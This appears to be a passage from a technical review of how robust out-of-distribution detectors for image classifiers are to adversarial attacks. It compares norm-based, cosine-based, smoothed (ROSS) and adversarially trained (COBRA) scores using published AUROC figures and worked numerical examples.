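Feature density estimates generalise the Mahalanobis distance, which is, up to constants, the negative logarithm of a Gaussian density. A Gaussian makes very long vectors improbable, but a normalizing flow can learn other shapes. In the study described earlier, the flow's likelihood showed no correlation with the norm, so we can't assume that a learned density would detect norm inflation.

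Gradient statistics can use the norm in opposite ways, depending on the loss. GradNorm compares the prediction with a uniform one, and its score rises when the vector lengthens and the prediction stays confident. Suppose the loss instead compares the prediction with the class that the network itself predicts. The L1 size of the last layer's gradient is then

‖h‖₁ × 2(1 − p)

where p is the top probability. A large value now suggests an unusual image. The clean vector (10, 0) gives about 0.0009 and the boundary point (5, 5) gives 10, so this version would flag an attack that stops at the boundary. At (0, 14) the value is about 0.00002, because the second factor shrinks much faster than the norm grows. An attack that overshoots the boundary thus makes both versions report a familiar image.

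Only some of these alternatives have been compared directly with a norm-scaled score. Both studies tested the Mahalanobis distance and the energy score on the same attacked images as a norm-scaled score. Lorenz and colleagues also tested KNN, and Kalita and Singh also tested embedding drift. Neither study's attack results include LID, a normalizing flow or GradNorm, so they don't test the reasoning above about those three methods.

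### Cosine paths through the layers

If an image's features end up in the wrong class, they must have moved away from the right one at some point in the network. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2025) look for this shift in *Are classical deep neural networks weakly adversarially robust?* At every block of the network, they store the average feature vector of each class, scaled to length 1. For a test image, they compute the cosine similarity to each class average at each block, take a weighted sum over the blocks for each class, and keep the highest total. A low total means that the image's features were not consistently similar to those of any one class.

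With three equally weighted blocks, a clean truck image might have similarities of 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8 to the truck class, which average 0.70. An attacked cat image might have similarities of 0.6, 0.5 and 0.3 to "cat" and 0.4, 0.5 and 0.8 to "truck". It is as similar to "truck" at the last block as the real truck is, but its best average is only 0.57. Sun and colleagues leave out the final blocks because attacked images already resemble the wrong class there.

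With a threshold of 0.6855, the method detected 80.28% of attacked CIFAR-10 images on a ResNet-20 and 82.8% on a ResNet-18. The attack was AutoPGD, a version of PGD that adapts its step size, run for 20 steps with a budget of 8/255.

These rates look better than they are. Sun and colleagues say that the method uses no prior information about the attack, but they chose the threshold to separate clean images from attacked ones, which requires attacked images. They also give no false-positive rate, though we can work out a lower bound from their classification results. Images that pass the detector go to the ordinary classifier, and flagged images go to a vote among the middle layers. With this setup, clean accuracy on the ResNet-20 dropped from 92.03% to 82.77%. Only flagged images can get a different label, so the detector must have flagged at least 9.3% of clean images. The bound is 12.2%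 on the ResNet-18. The other studies usually use a false-positive rate of 5%.

Cosine similarity ignores the length of the feature vectors at every block, so inflating their norms alone can't affect the result. It is unknown whether this helps, because Sun and colleagues didn't run a norm-based detector on the same images. They also didn't test an attack that accounts for the path.

### Score attacks on CSI and MSAD

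Everything so far concerns attackers who ignore the detector. *Mitigating Spurious Negative Pairs for Robust Industrial Anomaly Detection* (Mirzaei, Nafez and colleagues, 2025) attacks the score directly. The paper studies anomaly detection, where training uses only familiar images and no class labels. Its PGD attack lowered the scores of familiar images and raised those of foreign ones, using 1,000 steps, ten random starting points, and a budget of 4/255 for small images and 2/255 for large ones. The table gives average AUROC over ten datasets, and COBRA is the paper's own method.

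| Method | Score | Adversarial training | Clean | Attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CSI | Norm times cosine | No | 83.6% | 4.2% |
| MSAD | Angle to nearby training vectors | No | 86.2% | 3.7% |
| ZARND | Nearest neighbours among pretrained features | Yes | 80.4% | 39.7% |
| COBRA | Cosine to the nearest training vector | Yes | 84.1% | 65.8% |

MSAD doesn't use the norm, but it failed as badly as CSI, which does. Under attack, CSI had the higher AUROC on six datasets and MSAD on four. Dropping the norm is therefore not enough to make a detector robust. We can't tell from this comparison how much the norm contributed to CSI's failure, because the two methods use different networks and training.

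An angular score fails because the attacker can change the feature vector's direction without lengthening it. Suppose the nearest training vector points along (0, 1) and an out-of-distribution image has the features (3, 4). The cosine between them is 0.8. If the attack sets the first feature to zero, the vector becomes (0, 4) and the cosine rises to 1, while the norm falls from 5 to 4. This attack would defeat a cosine threshold but make a threshold on the norm alone more likely to flag the image.

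The AUROCs drop far below 50% partly because the attack changes the scores of both familiar and foreign images. If familiar images score 0.9 and foreign ones 0.6, lowering the first score and raising the second by 0.2 gives 0.7 and 0.8, which reverses the ranking. An attack on foreign images alone would have to raise their scores by more than 0.3 to reverse it.

### Why COBRA's score doesn't explain its robustness

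COBRA creates artificial foreign images by distorting familiar ones, for example by shuffling tiles or erasing regions. It then trains the network to place each distorted image far from its original, even when an attacker perturbs either of them. At test time it scores an image by its ordinary similarity to the nearest training vector.

The same score can be nearly useless or fairly robust under attack, depending on how the network was trained. In an appendix, Mirzaei and colleagues report training COBRA on clean images only, with everything else unchanged. The average clean AUROC rose from 84.1% to 90.7%, but AUROC under attack fell to between 1.0% and 5.8%, depending on the dataset. On CIFAR-10 it was 1.7%, compared with 62.3% after adversarial training.

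The appendix also compares three scores under a fixed training method: the similarity score, the probability that a small classifier on top of the network assigns to "artificial foreign image", and the sum of the two. Replacing the similarity with the probability lowered AUROC under attack by 2.3 to 6.6 points across four datasets. The choice between these scores matters far less than adversarial training, which made a difference of about 60 points on CIFAR-10.

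None of the three is the norm. In the main text the similarity is a cosine, but in the appendix it is a plain inner product, which would include the norms of both vectors. The two are equal if the network scales its outputs to length 1, as contrastive methods usually do. Either way, nobody compared scores with and without the norm on the same network. That comparison would require attacking the norm alone, the CSI product and the cosine separately, on both an ordinary network and an adversarially trained one.

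Some of COBRA's results are also implausible, because its AUROC was higher under attack than on clean images. It rose from 92.8% to 96.4% on MNIST and from 60.7% to 84.9% on the carpet images of an industrial dataset. Leaving the images unchanged would have been a stronger attack, so either the attack failed to find its best perturbation or the figures contain an error. Without MNIST, COBRA's average under attack falls only from 65.8% to 62.4%, so the overall conclusion still holds, but its true robustness could be lower on the other datasets too.

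It also depends on the budget. COBRA trained with perturbations of 4/255 on small images, and at 8/255 its CIFAR-10 AUROC dropped to 47.4%.

Adversarial training was combined with extra foreign images before COBRA. Mirzaei and colleagues cite *Your Out-of-Distribution Detection Method is Not Robust!* (Azizmalayeri and colleagues, 2022) as an example of this approach, and also for the weakness of existing detectors. *Adversarially Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection Using Lyapunov-Stabilized Embeddings* (Mirzaei and Mathis, 2024) describes the approach's drawback, which is that adversarial training needs more varied data than ordinary training, and test images can be foreign in many ways that the extra dataset doesn't cover. COBRA uses distorted images to try to avoid collecting such a dataset. Its AUROC under attack averaged 71.0% on four datasets with these artificial foreign images and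 41.3% without any.

### Smoothing the score

Adversarial training means retraining the network. ROSS, which Stoica, Hekal and Lomuscio (2026), in *A Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection Framework via Synergistic Smoothing*, propose, leaves the network unchanged. It adds random noise to an image 25 times, computes an existing score for each copy and takes the median, M. It also measures how unstable the score is, using the median absolute deviation D, the typical distance of the 25 scores from their median. The final score is

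S = min(T, M) + max(0, M − T) × (1 + λ/D)

where T is a threshold that 95% of held-out familiar images exceed, and λ is 0.05. Images whose median is below T get no bonus. Suppose T is 8 and two images both have a median of 10. If D is 1, the score is 8 + 2 × 1.05 = 10.1. If D is 0.05, it is 8 + 2 × 2 = 12. The steadier image looks more familiar.

Stoica and colleagues attacked CIFAR-10 detectors with 40 steps of PGD. These are the AUROCs when the attacker raises the scores of foreign images, averaged over six foreign datasets:

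| Score | 2/255 | 4/255 | 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 57.8% | 25.1% | 3.8% |
| Energy | 55.2% | 22.9% | 3.2% |
| fDBD | 69.5% | 43.5% | 17.9% |
| ROSS on energy | 80.6% | 70.0% | 51.2% |
| ROSS on fDBD | 81.0% | 74.6% | 58.8% |

In this comparison, the three unsmoothed scores used the same networks and data. The norm-scaled energy score and the bounded softmax score failed about equally. fDBD held up better, though it also did much worse than random guessing at a perturbation size of 8/255. It measures how far the features lie from the decision boundaries relative to their distance from the average training feature vector, so increasing the feature norm alone helps the attacker less.

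ROSS improved every score that Stoica and colleagues combined it with. But at an attack strength of 8/255, ROSS combined with the energy score did about as well as guessing and accepted 93.7% of the attacked foreign images. With CIFAR-100 as the familiar data, it reached 43.9%.

The noise worsens detection on clean images. Without an attack, ROSS reached 84.4% on energy and 86.6% on fDBD. The supplement to *A Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection Framework via Synergistic Smoothing* varies the noise for GEN, a score based on the spread of the class probabilities. Raising the noise level from 0.025 to 0.1 increased the AUROC under attack at 8/255 from 18.9% to 54.3%, but lowered clean AUROC from 91.2% to 84.7%. It also raised the share of clean foreign images accepted from 32.2% to 45.8%. That is over 40% more foreign images accepted without an attack, although the supplement calls this a minimal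 sacrifice.

Unlike earlier perturbation methods, ROSS also performs similarly whether an attacker lowers the scores of in-distribution images or raises those of out-of-distribution images. PRO, one of the earlier methods, alters each image to lower its score before testing it. At an attack strength of 4/255, PRO on fDBD had an AUROC of 72.4% against the first attack but only 47.6% against the second, while ROSS on fDBD had 74.3% and 74.6%.

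All of these attacks targeted the underlying score without accounting for the smoothing. Stoica and colleagues also tried an attack that accounts for ROSS and its noise, but report that it was weaker, with AUROC about three points higher. They tested it at only one budget, with five noisy copies, so a stronger attack on the complete detector may still exist.

### Rejecting unusually long vectors

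If attacks lengthen feature vectors beyond the range of natural images, a detector could set both an upper and a lower limit on the norm. The label-attack results give some indirect support for this. On ImageNet, the energy score ranked attacked images above clean ones in 99.88% of pairs, so an upper limit on the energy would have caught nearly all of those PGD attacks. In Kalita and Singh's tests, the share was 97.8% at 8/255 but only 63.4% at 2/255. An upper limit works when the attack raises the energy far above clean levels. DeepFool lowers the energy, so the limit would miss it.

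These figures are for energy, and a limit on the norm might do better or worse. ReAct is close to a test of limiting the features themselves, because it caps every activation before computing the energy. On the ImageNet PGD images it reached an AUROC of 4.2%, compared with 0.1% for plain energy. But ReAct caps large activations rather than rejecting the input, so the capped features can still lead to a confident prediction of the wrong class.

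The same distinction applies to clipping the whole vector. *Sharpness-Aware Geometric Defense for Robust Out-Of-Distribution Detection* (2025), a method that combines adversarial training with curved feature spaces, shortens any vector h that is longer than r:

h′ = min(1, r/‖h‖) × h

*Sharpness-Aware Geometric Defense for Robust Out-Of-Distribution Detection* (2025) uses clipping to keep training stable, not as a defence. Its detector measures distances between vectors of length 1, which clipping doesn't affect because it never changes a vector's direction.

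An upper limit also has a drawback on clean data. In the invented example at the start, a lower threshold of 12 accepted 95% of the familiar images and two of ten foreign ones. If an upper limit rejects the longest familiar vector, whose norm is 30, the lower threshold has to fall to 8 to keep accepting 95% of the familiar images, and six of the ten foreign images then pass. In models where natural foreign images have the longer vectors, as Müller and Hein often found, an upper limit could be worthwhile even without an attacker.

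The limit might not catch the attack in that example anyway, because none of the foreign images' norms exceeds 28.5 even after the attacker adds 12 to each. Familiar images have a wide range of norms, and an attacker only has to move the foreign images' norms into that range.

An attacker who knows the rule can aim for that range. A norm limit constrains only one number, so the vector in a layer with 512 features can still move in 511 dimensions. The limit does force the attacker to turn the vector. In the earlier example, where the score was norm times cosine and the threshold was 8, the attacker needed a norm of 16 at a cosine of 0.5. If the detector also rejects norms above 12, the cosine has to reach at least 0.67, which may take a larger perturbation. The attacks on MSAD show that turning the vector is often possible within a small perturbation budget.

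The upper limit also gives an attacker who wants to disable the system a new way to get familiar images rejected, by lengthening their feature vectors past the limit. A detector with only a lower threshold would still accept those images.

The Mahalanobis score restricts both the length and direction of the feature vector, yet it failed against the two score attacks described earlier, Fort's and the one in *A New Kind of Adversarial Example*. A limit on the norm alone restricts such an attacker less, so it is unlikely to offer better protection.
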